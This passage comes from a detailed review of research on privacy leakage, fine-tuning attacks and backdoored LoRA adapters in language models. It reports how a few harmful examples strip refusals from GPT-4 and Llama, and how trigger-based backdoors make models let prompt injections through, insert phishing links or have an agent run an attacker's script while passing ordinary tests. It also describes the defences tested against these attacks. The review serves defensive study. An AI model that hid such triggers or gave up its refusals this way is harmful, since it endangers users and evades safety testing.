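Random guessing would find 1%, so the attack extracted almost no information from the smallest LoRA model. The gap narrows from a factor of 55 to a factor of 6 as the models grow. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the narrowing is some reason to doubt that LoRA protects a much larger model as well as it protected GPT-2.

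Suppose an attacker holds 10,000 patient records, 100 of which were in the tuning data. At these rates, the attack on the LoRA-tuned Llama-2 would find about 18 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 other records, so most of the records it flagged would be false positives. With full fine-tuning, the attack would find 99 of the 100 and also wrongly flag 99 others.

*LoRA-Leak* ran fifteen attacks against LoRA-tuned models and reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On Llama-2, the best attacks reached 0.765 for news, 0.721 for assistant conversations and 0.775 for medical questions. These figures contradict an earlier study, which tried only one kind of attack and concluded that LoRA-tuned models were safe from membership inference. But AUC averages over every false-positive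 rate, so an attack with an AUC of 0.775 may still find few members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

*LoRA-Leak* assumes an attacker who also holds the model's weights, which is more than query access. It does so partly because weaker attackers in earlier studies still needed the probability of each word in the record, and the commercial interfaces the paper examined, including OpenAI's, didn't provide it in that form. Someone with an ordinary chat window wouldn't have these probabilities, which are the main signal for the attack.

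A model can also leak training data by repeating it. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) checked the output of tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3 models for copied training text and found almost none after LoRA, far less than after full fine-tuning. This test has no false-positive rate because it looks for reproduced text rather than classifying records. In both comparisons, LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning, probably because a small adapter has less room to store individual examples.

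The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the trained weights, usually by adding noise during training. It puts a mathematical bound on what membership inference can achieve, but usually makes the model less accurate. *LoRA-Leak* tested it alongside three simpler measures: weight decay (which discourages large weights), dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training), and leaving certain layers untuned. Only dropout and leaving layers untuned reduced leakage while keeping the model useful. Dropout may be the better choice for a company with mildly sensitive data, but it offers no guarantee, and a stronger attack could undo the benefit.

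### What was the training data like as a whole?

Property inference means using a model to work out a proportion in its training data, rather than facts about any single record. A hospital may not want outsiders to know what share of its patients have a stigmatised disease, and a shop may want to hide that most of its customers are poor.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested whether an attacker could infer the share of female patients in the doctor-patient conversations used to tune a model. They built training sets in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. The attacker, who could only query the tuned model, had it write many consultations and counted how many of the invented patients were female. The attack assumes that the share of female patients in these consultations is roughly the same as in the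 training data.

The attack's success depended on which part of the conversation the model had learned to predict. When training covered both the patients' messages and the doctors' replies, the estimates from a Llama 3 model were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The errors were 6 to 24 points when training covered only the replies, because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. Zhang and colleagues' method of stealing tuning questions also works only when training covers the users' messages.

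Just 500 generated samples brought the error below 2 points in the more exposed setting. Asking the model for the percentage worked badly. Its answers were close when the true share was 50% but off by 16 to 18 points otherwise, as if it answered "about half" regardless of the data.

An attacker who has similar conversations can do better in the harder setting. Huang and colleagues trained at least 35 models of their own on data with known proportions, recorded how often each used telling words, and used the pattern to estimate the proportions in the target's training data. This cut the errors for Llama 3 to between 7 and 11 points. The attack takes much more work and requires knowing the base model and training method. When the attacker used the wrong base model, the error for one target rose from about 7 points to 20.

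These results have no false-positive rate because the attacker estimates a percentage rather than a yes or no. The accuracy of the estimates varies by property. The share of conversations about mental disorders was 5.1%, and the best estimate missed it by 0.6 points. For childbirth, at 10.6%, the best estimate was 4.6 points off. The base model rarely wrote about childbirth before tuning, and tuning may not have fully changed that.

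LoRA's advantage on single records may not extend to proportions. A proportion is a pattern across thousands of examples, which is what an adapter is meant to learn, and learning it takes little capacity. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues compared ways of setting up the training task, not LoRA with full fine-tuning.

Differential privacy is unsuited to this attack because it hides the influence of any one patient, and the secret is about all of them together. The owner could discard examples until the proportions match some public figure, but would then have less to train on. Changing how randomly the model picks its words also distorts the attacker's count, but this may fail against someone who knows the usual setting. Where the service only needs replies, training on the replies alone is an easy precaution, but it won't hide facts that the replies also contain. Doctors naturally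 mention mental and digestive disorders in their replies, and for these the attack on Llama 3 was off by less than 2 points even when the model was trained on replies alone.

### Does honest adaptation make harmful answers easier to get?

Users can look for wording that gets past a model's refusals whether or not the model has an adapter. Adaptation can also make such wording unnecessary. A company tuning a model for a harmless purpose may accidentally weaken its refusals and then offer it to the public, and an attacker could then get harmful answers just by asking for them.

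In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They tuned each model on ordinary conversations, using LoRA, prompt tuning, P-tuning (a variant of prompt tuning) and IA³, which multiplies some of the network's internal signals by trained numbers. They then sent each tuned model 330 harmful requests in eleven categories, such as fraud and malware, and had a separate model judge the responses. The safety score is the percentage judged safe.

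Across 235 tuned models, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. That average combines increases and decreases. LoRA and IA³ tended to maintain or improve safety, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce it. P-tuning lowered the score in all eleven categories, and prompt tuning in seven. IA³ was the most predictable, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 11 for P-tuning.

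The base model mattered as much as the method:

| Base model | Safety score before tuning | Effect of honest tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.9 | Little change with any method |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1 | Lower on average in all eleven categories |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9 | Slightly higher on average |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | Large changes in both directions, depending on the method |

Gemma was the only base model with a statistically significant average decline. Mistral's gains with LoRA and IA³ call for caution, because its developer released it without safety training and it had far more room to improve. Even after a ten-point gain, a Mistral model is still much less safe than a Llama model that hasn't improved.

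Taraghi and colleagues suggest that the adaptation method affects safety because prompt-based methods change how the model represents its input and may bypass the refusals, whereas LoRA and IA³ leave more of the original behaviour intact. They did not test this explanation directly. The learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the choice of conversation dataset had little consistent effect on safety.

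For most deployments the pattern is mildly reassuring. Of nearly 50,000 adapters that the researchers collected from Hugging Face, 96% used LoRA and only about 2% used prompt tuning or P-tuning. But in an additional experiment with 96 models tuned on programming examples, overall safety fell significantly below that of the base models, although LoRA and IA³ again usually did less damage. The researchers also excluded 29 of their original 264 models that crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this may hide some of the worst cases. They sent each request to the model only once, whereas a determined user would rephrase and try again. They also studied only models tuned without malicious intent. Deliberate removal of refusals, and the damage that harmless examples can do in commercial tuning services, involve an attacker or customer who controls the training.

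An operator who checks only the overall safety score can miss a serious loss in one category and could release a model that has become worse at refusing the requests that matter most. Child abuse material and adult content were among the safest categories before tuning but had some of the largest average drops in safety after it, while safety on malware improved.

Tuning can't weaken an output filter, because the filter is separate from the model. Llama Guard 2, the judge in this study, was built for this kind of filtering, but Taraghi and colleagues used it only to grade answers to harmful requests, so their results don't show how many legitimate answers it would block. A medical or legal service would need to know that rate before relying on a filter, because its users' ordinary questions often resemble the ones a filter is meant to stop.

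## What does permission to fine-tune add?

Fine-tuning access lets an attacker change the weights that produce a model's refusals, something query access doesn't allow. In 2023, researchers trained both commercial and open models to answer most of the requests they normally refused, using as few as ten harmful examples and spending between 20 cents and about $245.

### Why a few examples can undo refusals

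Fine-tuning makes the answers in the training examples more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

**the sum, over all examples i, of −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)**

- **θ** stands for the original weights. With LoRA, Δθ is the scaled product B·A in each adapted matrix.
- **sᵢ** and **uᵢ** are the operator's standing instructions and the user's message.
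- **aᵢ** is the answer the customer wants.
- **p** is the probability that the model gives that answer.

A person who writes prompts can choose only u, and sometimes s. If the weights make a refusal likely for almost every wording of a harmful request, that person has to search for an exception. A person who tunes the model chooses Δθ, and the formula applies to harmful answers in the same way as to any others. Harmful examples may cover many subjects, but the model complies in all of them, so a weight change that makes those answers more likely tends to make the model comply with other requests too.

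Qi and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat a standing instruction to obey the user, then sent 330 harmful requests. GPT-4, acting as judge, put none of the answers in its most harmful category. After the models were tuned on ten examples and given the same instruction, GPT-4 put up to 87.3% of GPT-3.5's answers and up to 72.1% of Llama's in that category.

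Fine-tuning can undo refusals with surprisingly little data, vastly less than developers use to teach them. Qi and colleagues' smallest attack on Llama updated the weights only five times. They concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar proposal that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around a model's abilities and that further tuning replaces that wrapper with another.

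*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using an intact model's internal signals, then applied it to the same model after an attack that fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. Across six models, the classifier's AUC after the attack ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing. The attacked models still represent the difference between the two kinds of request but have stopped refusing the harmful ones.

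Versions of the models that had never had safety training separated the requests almost as well, at 0.907 to 0.944, so the separation doesn't mean that part of the safety training survived. Some of the signal comes from vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84.

### Tuning through a service and tuning a private copy

In the commercial services that the 2023 studies tested, customers controlled only the training data and the number of passes over it. The provider could read the data, control the rest of the training, examine the finished model and filter its output, because the model never left the provider's servers.

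None of this applies to downloaded weights. The developer's only chance to interfere comes before release, by making the weights themselves harder to retrain.

Several groups have tried to do that. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method that exposes a model to simulated attacks during safety training. In tests against attackers who varied the data, training objective and settings, the defence stayed vulnerable at certain learning rates, which set the size of each weight change, and with certain optimisers, which compute those changes. Attack success rose and then fell as the learning rate increased, so a developer who tests a few settings can't assume the ones in between are safe. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying settings and needs only one that works.

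### The first results, from 2023

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA to remove the refusals of a downloaded 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Qi and colleagues attacked both a hosted model and a downloaded one. Pelrine and colleagues used OpenAI's tuning service on GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, as did Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*.

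| Study | Model | Tuning examples | Cost | Harmful answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the service | 10 harmful | Under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, downloaded | 10 harmful | Not given | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4, through the service | 340 harmful | Under $245 | 6.8% → 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4, through the service | 100 harmless | Not given | 0.8% → 71.2% |

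The percentages in the last column come from different tests. Qi and colleagues counted only answers in the judge's most harmful category. Zhan and colleagues used 59 requests, had a person label the answers, and counted partial help as success. Pelrine and colleagues used 520 requests and added a prompting aid to each one. The original GPT-4 kept refusing even with the aid, so tuning was needed to make it comply, but the tuned model would have scored lower without the aid.

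Most of Zhan and colleagues' estimated cost was for labour. Writing the harmful requests cost $135 and the tuning about $63. They extrapolated the tuning figure from the price for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 tuning to the public. The answers in the training examples came from a weaker open model that no longer refused. The attackers therefore didn't need to know the answers they hoped to get from GPT-4, only to give it examples of compliance.

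GPT-4 lost little ability when fine-tuned. Its scores fell by at most three percentage points on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also still refused some harmful requests. When Zhan and colleagues asked about weapons, a topic unlike anything in the training examples, the tuned model refused direct questions and answered only after several turns of persuasion. In the case they compared, the same persuasion failed on the original model.

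Pelrine and colleagues' abstract also says that 15 harmful examples can remove "core safeguards from GPT-4", but those examples only taught the model to give hostile and conspiratorial answers about one politician, even to neutral questions. The examples made up less than 0.7% of the tuning data, so a company that tunes a model on its users' conversations could accidentally give it a similar bias.

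Honest customers can also weaken a model's refusals in general by fine-tuning it. When Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Taraghi and colleagues tested later models and found a much smaller average change, and LoRA often left safety intact or improved it. Li and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that LoRA tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised one small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95% and lowered a Qwen model's from 100% to 99%.

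However, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, report that harmless data easily degrades safety even with LoRA. Qi and colleagues' Llama figures come from retraining every weight of an older model, which may explain part of the gap. A customer can't tell from these results whether a particular job will degrade safety, and would have to measure refusals before and after tuning.

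### Where the damage appears in newer models

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reported that fine-tuning could still strip the safeguards from leading companies' newer models, both through commercial services and on open weights.

*Refusal Localizes* examined how this happens in six open models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion weights. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples and repeated each attack three times. Before tuning, every model refused at least 91% of a standard set of harmful requests. After 100 examples, none refused more than 6%. Fewer examples had less consistent effects. Five were enough to overcome refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, while for two of the other models ten were not enough but 25 were.

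To locate the damage, the researchers ran the intact and attacked models on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the attacked model's internal state with the intact model's, then let the attacked model continue. If it then refused, the later layers could still produce a refusal from an intact state, so the damage had to come from before that point.

Refusals returned abruptly as the researchers moved the transplant to higher layers. In Llama, which has 32 layers, a transplant at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, but one at layer 15 restored refusal to between 77% and 91%. In the other models, the change came between about half and four fifths of the way up the network.

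The researchers tried the obvious defence, freezing every layer up to that depth during training, and repeated the attack with 100 examples. Refusals again fell to almost nothing in all six models. In Llama, the point at which a transplant restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Training had produced the same behaviour by changing layers that had looked unimportant, so finding the layers that one attack relies on doesn't show which layers another attack would have to change.

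Freezing made the answers less harmful. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, rated 89% to 95% of the larger OLMo model's answers unsafe after the ordinary attack and 23% to 63% after the restricted attack. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe without being refusals rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these repeated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical. On Llama, however, Llama Guard still rated about nine in ten answers unsafe after the restricted attack.

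When the researchers froze all but the last one or two layers, the two OLMo models still refused between 33% and 96% of requests, while the other four models refused at most 13%. With a single trainable layer, the larger OLMo gave no answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe. But a customer who can train only one layer might not be able to teach the model much, and the study doesn't report how well such an adapter learns a legitimate task.

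Freezing was more useful against small amounts of harmful data. The researchers tuned Llama on 100 examples, most of them ordinary instructions and some of them harmful:

| Harmful share | Refusal rate, nothing frozen | Refusal rate, lower 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

At every share of harmful data, the model with frozen layers learned the ordinary task nearly as well as the unrestricted one. A provider could therefore use freezing to protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a little harmful material. Freezing won't stop an attacker, who can include more harmful material.

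The percentages may also be a poor guide for providers with larger jobs. Five per cent of 100 examples is five examples, and freezing held against five and ten harmful examples on their own but failed at 25. If the number matters more than the share, the 500 harmful examples in a set of 10,000 that is 5% harmful could overwhelm the defence. The study never used more than 100 harmful examples, so it doesn't show whether this would happen.

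### What a provider can do before, during and after training

**Screening the data** can only catch training examples that look harmful, and in 2023 it often missed even those. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful requests through three moderation tools, which flagged 17%, 6% and 4% of them. OpenAI's own check on tuning data blocked none of their attacks. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score.

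OpenAI's check later improved. Zhan and colleagues found that their examples still passed after the company's first changes, but Pelrine and colleagues later found that the check blocked those examples. It also blocked their own openly harmful datasets, including some with only ten examples. Harmless-looking data can also weaken safeguards. In Li and colleagues' tests, ten such examples cut refusals from 100% to 22% on one small model and from 74% to 6% on another. Screening also reduces privacy, because the provider has to inspect data that a hospital or law firm may not want to share.

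**Constraining the update** depends on the provider running the training, and on limits to what the model can learn hurting attackers more than honest customers. In the simplest version, the provider adds its own examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples, mixing in 100 refusal examples cut its rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%.

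More elaborate methods did worse in Li and colleagues' tests. Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data during training, lowered the share of harmful outputs from about 90% to 78% on two small models when the tuning data included 200 harmful examples. SaLoRA restricts the adapter to changes that should not affect the weights most important for safety. When 250 of about 5,000 examples were harmful, the models still answered 84% and 88% of harmful requests, down from 96% and 94% with ordinary LoRA. Neither method would do much to stop a determined attacker, although SaLoRA kept refusals at 99% when all the tuning data was benign.

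A provider can also correct the adapter after training. *Refusal Localizes* removed the two strongest directions of change from each matrix in the update, which brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% on four models after a short, narrow attack. Ordinary variations in training weakened the repair. On Llama it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attack, 74% when the adapter covered more of the network, and 35% when training also went on for longer. An attacker who knew about the repair trained an adapter that it could not fix at all. A statistical warning for failed repairs caught only 3 of 14 failures at a setting meant to flag 5% of honest adapters.

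Another repair, Safe LoRA, projects the adapter onto directions associated with safety training. A version of it restored refusals to between 80% and 96% after ordinary attacks on Llama. But it also shrank the update to between 8% and 17% of its original size, and shrinking the update by the same amount without using safety directions restored refusals to between 28% and 78%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from discarding most of what the customer trained.

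**Testing the tuned model** is reliable only if the test requests resemble the ones an attacker will send later. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 to give harmful answers only when a request contained a trigger. On a standard safety test, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger added, it gave harmful answers to 63.3%. Tests can also miss harmful behavior when nobody has deliberately planted a backdoor. One of Pelrine and colleagues' versions of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3.5% of plain requests and to 80.8% when they added their prompting aid.

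Testers also have to decide what to count. Across 91,090 answers in *Refusal Localizes*, a check for refusal phrases and Llama Guard's safety rating disagreed on more than a tenth. Most of the disagreements were over answers that contained no refusal but were still safe. Counting only refusals of harmful requests can also make a broken model look good. One attempted repair brought a Qwen model back to refusing 98% of harmful requests, but it then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.

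**Filtering the outputs** works only if the provider keeps hosting the model and harmful answers are recognisable on their own. If the base model is public, a customer who can download the adapter can run both without the filter. On a hosted model, a filter like Llama Guard could probably catch most direct answers to obviously harmful requests, since it rated 84% to 98% of the attacked models' answers unsafe in *Refusal Localizes*. It would be less help with the biased answers about a politician, which look like ordinary opinions, or with advice that is dangerous only in context.

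**Vetting customers** relies on a provider being able to tell from someone's identity or history what they will do with a model. Training at these prices deters nobody, so anyone with an account and a payment card could try an attack under self-serve fine-tuning, which OpenAI has since moved to close. Identity checks make repeated attempts harder and give investigators someone to question afterwards. They don't help when an honest customer uploads data that someone else has poisoned, or when ordinary data accidentally weakens refusals. Someone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions.

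### Restricting adapters to what trusted adapters have learned

Most of the methods above try to make harmful updates harder to learn, but still leave them possible. Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, tries to rule them out. The method relies on the idea that adapters for legitimate tasks resemble one another, so their weights occupy a small part of the space of possible changes. If a customer's training can move only within that part, it may be unable to represent a malicious change.

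Polly collected 196 public LoRA adapters for flan-t5-large, a small language model from Google, and identified the main directions in which they vary. Training a new adapter then means choosing 128 numbers that set how far to move in each direction. On clean classification tasks that the collection covered well, this restricted method matched ordinary LoRA. When Polly poisoned the training data by inverting the labels, ordinary LoRA learned the wrong labels and its accuracy fell to between 3% and 26%, while the restricted method kept 62% to 96%.

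These percentages measure correct classifications. Polly did not test whether the method preserves refusals. Inverted labels are also an easy attack for this defence to counter, because no useful adapter in the collection would have learned to give systematically wrong answers.

A second experiment is more informative about attackers who know the defence. Polly's attacker trained a backdoor using only the permitted directions. The attack succeeded 8% of the time on a task where the target behaviour was unlike anything in the collection, compared with 100% for ordinary LoRA. It succeeded 85% of the time on a second task, where many legitimate adapters also produce the target behaviour. Polly acknowledges that two tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the results are what one would expect if the defence blocks only unfamiliar behaviour.

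That would be a problem for refusals. Most adapters teach a model to answer questions directly, and answering harmful questions is the same behaviour on a different subject. The permitted directions might therefore include a general push towards compliance. A test on a chat model with safety training would show whether they do.

The method could still help a provider flag suspicious fine-tuning jobs. When Polly supplied garbage data, the restricted model could not fit it, and its training error was 120 times higher than on clean data. A provider could stop such a job and inspect the customer's data. This check would also stop some honest customers' jobs, because ordinary LoRA did better on tasks that the collection covered poorly. The provider also has to trust the collection, since a malicious adapter in it would add its own direction to the permitted ones.

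### Do defences work outside the setting they were built for?

Researchers usually test a defence against the kind of attack it was designed to stop. Li and colleagues also tested five pairings in which the attack and the defence belonged to different stages of a model's lifecycle. The models had 1 to 4 billion weights, and every attack was a backdoor. In three of the pairings, the attacker added the backdoor during tuning, and its trigger made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

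| Backdoor | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added during tuning | Antidote, which deletes suspicious weights after tuning | Attack success fell from 84% to 44% on one model and stayed level or rose on the other four |
| Added during tuning | Safe LoRA | Fell by 8 to 26 points on four models and stayed at 100% on the fifth |
| Added during tuning | BEAT, which looks for triggers in incoming requests | Caught at most 2% of triggered requests when it wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones |
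| Spread through a published adapter | Safe LoRA | Fell by 4 points or less, from 90% or higher in nearly every case |
| Placed in the vectors that represent input words | Three methods that harden a model before tuning | Stayed between 98% and 100% in all nine combinations |

Antidote did the most damage on a 3-billion-weight Llama base model that had no safety training. Attack success rose from 64% to 98%, and the share of harmful requests the model answered without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%. The method identifies weights that matter for harmful behaviour, and in a model that did not reliably refuse, it apparently removed whatever restraint there was. Antidote worked best on the safety-trained version of the same model, so a provider would need to know how well a model refuses before deciding whether to use Antidote.

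Some of Safe LoRA's gains may be noise. Li and colleagues tested each model on 50 requests, so a single answer changes the success rate by two percentage points. The starting success rate for the same backdoor on the same model also differed by as much as ten points between the first two experiments. Safe LoRA's reductions of 10 and 12 points on the two larger Llama models are hardly larger than that difference. Its 26-point reduction on a Qwen model is more convincing.

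BEAT's failure is the most striking because its developers reported almost perfect detection on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. BEAT checks whether a suspicious request makes the model less likely to refuse a known harmful question. Three of the five models in Li and colleagues' experiment had no safety training, so BEAT had little refusal behaviour to measure, and on all three it rated clean requests as more suspicious than triggered ones. Even on the model where it performed best, BEAT was too unreliable to use.

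The kind of adapter can matter as much as the stage. Li and colleagues separately tested Obliviate, a defence for customers whose base model already contains a backdoor. It brought attack success below 50% in all four trials with inserted adapter layers. With LoRA, which nearly everyone uses, attack success after the defence ranged from 10% to 100%.

These experiments are less informative about simply removing refusals, where there is no trigger to find and the attacker doesn't care whether the change is visible. They suggest that a provider should test a defence on its own models, with its own tuning method, before relying on published figures. Li and colleagues recommend combining defences from different stages, which seems sensible when the defences fail in different cases. However, all five of their experiments applied one defence at a time, so they don't show how much a combination would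 help or whether one defence would interfere with another.

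## What can an attacker do by publishing an adapter?

An attacker who publishes an adapter changes every system that loads it, whereas one who tunes a private copy of a model affects only their own system. The publisher controls everything about the adapter, including its description page, but not the base model or who downloads the file.

*The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 security conference paper by Dong, Xue and colleagues, points out that a publisher can use an adapter's description page to recommend particular phrases to users, and one of those phrases can be the trigger.

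An unknown account can also spread an adapter more easily than a whole model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues argue in *LoRATK* (2025) that a model from a developer without a track record rarely gains users, but that people will try a stranger's adapter because doing so takes almost no effort.

### A backdoor from 25 examples

The most detailed measurements come from Lelle's security filter, a LoRA adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The clean tuning set has 546 texts, each labelled as harmless or a prompt injection (an attempt to hijack an AI system). Lelle copied 25 of the injections, put a reference to an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards) in front of each, labelled the copies harmless and added them to the set. The copies made up 4.4% of the enlarged set. Lelle gives 4.2%, which is 23 divided by the original 546.

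The test set had 116 texts, 60 of which were injections. Without the trigger, the backdoored adapter labelled 95.7% of the texts correctly, the same as an adapter trained only on clean data. All 60 injections got past the backdoored adapter when they began with the trigger. This result comes from a single training run, and a backdoor that worked 98% of the time would also let all 60 through in about three tests out of ten.

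To see how the backdoor develops, Lelle trained three adapters for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. The table shows some of the averages.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Standard deviation across runs | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points | 94.5% |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 points | 95.1% |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points | 95.4% |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points | 95.1% |
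| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points | 95.7% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points | 95.7% |

In a single run with ten examples, the adapter let through one injection in 60, the same as a clean adapter. So the attack goes from ineffective to reliable within about 15 more examples.

Over this range, the model also goes from learning something close to a memorised phrase to learning a general rule about RFCs. At 15 examples, one adapter responded to the exact trigger 25% of the time and to other RFC references 16% of the time. At 25 examples, these rates were 100% and 92%.

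Lelle attributes the large differences between runs in the middle of the range to the random choice of which injections to poison. The experiment can't confirm this, because the same random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. The differences hardly matter to a publisher, who can train several adapters, test them and upload the best. They matter more to an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's tuning data and has to accept the resulting adapter.

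### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

A buyer who tests the filter on labelled texts measures

**accuracy = (1 − q)·a + q·b**

- **q** is the share of test texts that contain the trigger.
- **a** is the filter's accuracy on texts without the trigger.
- **b** is its accuracy on texts with the trigger.

In an ordinary test set q is zero, so b has no effect on the result, and a larger test set of the same kind doesn't change that. Even if one of the 116 texts contained the trigger, a wrong answer on it would lower the score by only 0.9 points, which is less than the 2.3 points by which the averages in the table vary for no apparent reason.

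Looking only at injections doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because without the trigger, the clean adapter and the one with 25 poisoned examples both caught 91.7% of them. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to include something close to the trigger in the test, and only the publisher knows the trigger.

### Rank, model size and the choice of trigger

A smaller adapter stores the backdoor less reliably. When Lelle kept the 25 poisoned examples but halved the rank from 16 to 8, attack success averaged 52.8% over three runs. At rank 32, it was 100% in all three runs. Accuracy without the trigger stayed between 95% and 97% throughout. This fits Liang and colleagues' argument that LoRA resists backdoors because it has limited capacity to learn a hidden rule. But that resistance gives users little protection, because the publisher chooses the rank. Lelle didn't test whether more poisoned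 examples would make up for a lower rank.

A larger base model made the attack easier. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the attack succeeded an average of 25.6% of the time with 5 poisoned examples, 85.0% with 10, and 96.1% with 15, about three times the small model's rate at the same count. With 5 examples, the rate ranged from 3% in one run to 58% in another. Dong and colleagues also found the smallest of three LLaMA models the hardest to attack.

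The publisher chooses the trigger phrase but can't be sure which part of it the model will learn. The Qwen adapter with 25 poisoned examples responded to most RFC references, but only 20% of the time to similar citations of other technical authorities. Lelle used the same data to tune three adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Two of them ignored the RFC and responded to the first word of the trigger, "per". They let through 89% and 96% of injections that began with that word in lower case. They also responded to a nonsense phrase whose first word only started with those three letters.

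A backdoor like that would sometimes fire by accident, so the model's owner would be more likely to notice it. The third Llama adapter succeeded only 27% to 30% of the time. On the small Qwen model, a longer trigger made of common words had an average success rate of 79.4%. Lelle can't explain why the two model families learned different parts of the same phrase, which suggests that attackers can't reliably predict which part a model will learn either. But they can find out by testing the adapter before release.

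### Making an adapter that people want

Dong and colleagues consider an attacker who owns one consumer graphics card. The attacker wants the trigger to work, and wants the adapter to behave normally otherwise and be good enough to attract downloads. They targeted LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights and ChatGLM2, a Chinese-English model with 6 billion.

They compared three attacks:

- **Plain poisoning** inserts the same trigger and the same malicious sentence into some of the tuning examples.
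- **Polished** has a stronger language model rewrite the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the malicious content read naturally. This cost less than $20 per dataset.
- **Fusion** needs no data for the adapter's advertised task. The attacker trains a heavily poisoned adapter on unrelated conversations, then adds its weights to those of a good adapter that someone else has published.

In the first set of tests, the trigger made the model include a phishing link or recommend an invented drug. When 5% of the data was malicious, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model included the phishing link in about half of its triggered answers after plain poisoning and in nearly all of them after Fusion.

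The more elaborate method, Polished, wasn't always better. On ChatGLM2, plain poisoning with 100 examples (1% of the data) made the model recommend the drug in more than 90% of triggered answers, while Polished did so in less than 20%. The rewritten examples rarely used the same sentence twice, so the adapter probably had no fixed wording to learn.

Users would have had little reason to suspect the infected models. Without the trigger, the malicious content appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. Thirty volunteers who compared answers from clean and infected models rated the infected models' answers slightly better on average.

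Dong and colleagues also attacked an agent, a model that can use software tools. The agent was the largest LLaMA model, which could run commands on a computer. The trigger was a request to install a popular code editor, and the hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's address. They tested the attack with a harmless script and 100 rewordings of the request.

The best Fusion adapter produced a working command for 86% of the rewordings. Two others, with less poisoned data, did so for 28% and 23%, and the best result from plain poisoning was 64%. None of the adapters tried to fetch the script in response to 100 unrelated commands. In a second attack, meant to make an agent send phishing emails, plain poisoning worked in up to 63% of tests. Fusion failed, possibly because the email tool's instructions were longer and the trigger was a smaller part of the input.

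Checking the weights for unusual patterns did not help identify the infected adapters, because a harmless adapter trained with the same settings looked much like them. Further training on clean conversations, for up to twice as long as the original training, left the backdoors largely working.

In the third defence, testers sent each model 600 requests of the kind that might contain a trigger. The results were more promising than the overall verdict. One Fusion adapter on the largest model gave the phishing link 22 times, a rate of 3.7%, compared with at most 0.2% on ordinary questions. A single unexplained link should be enough to start an investigation. But the testers knew what kind of request to imitate, and the other infected adapters produced malicious output for at most 1% of the requests.

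### Infecting an adapter without its training data

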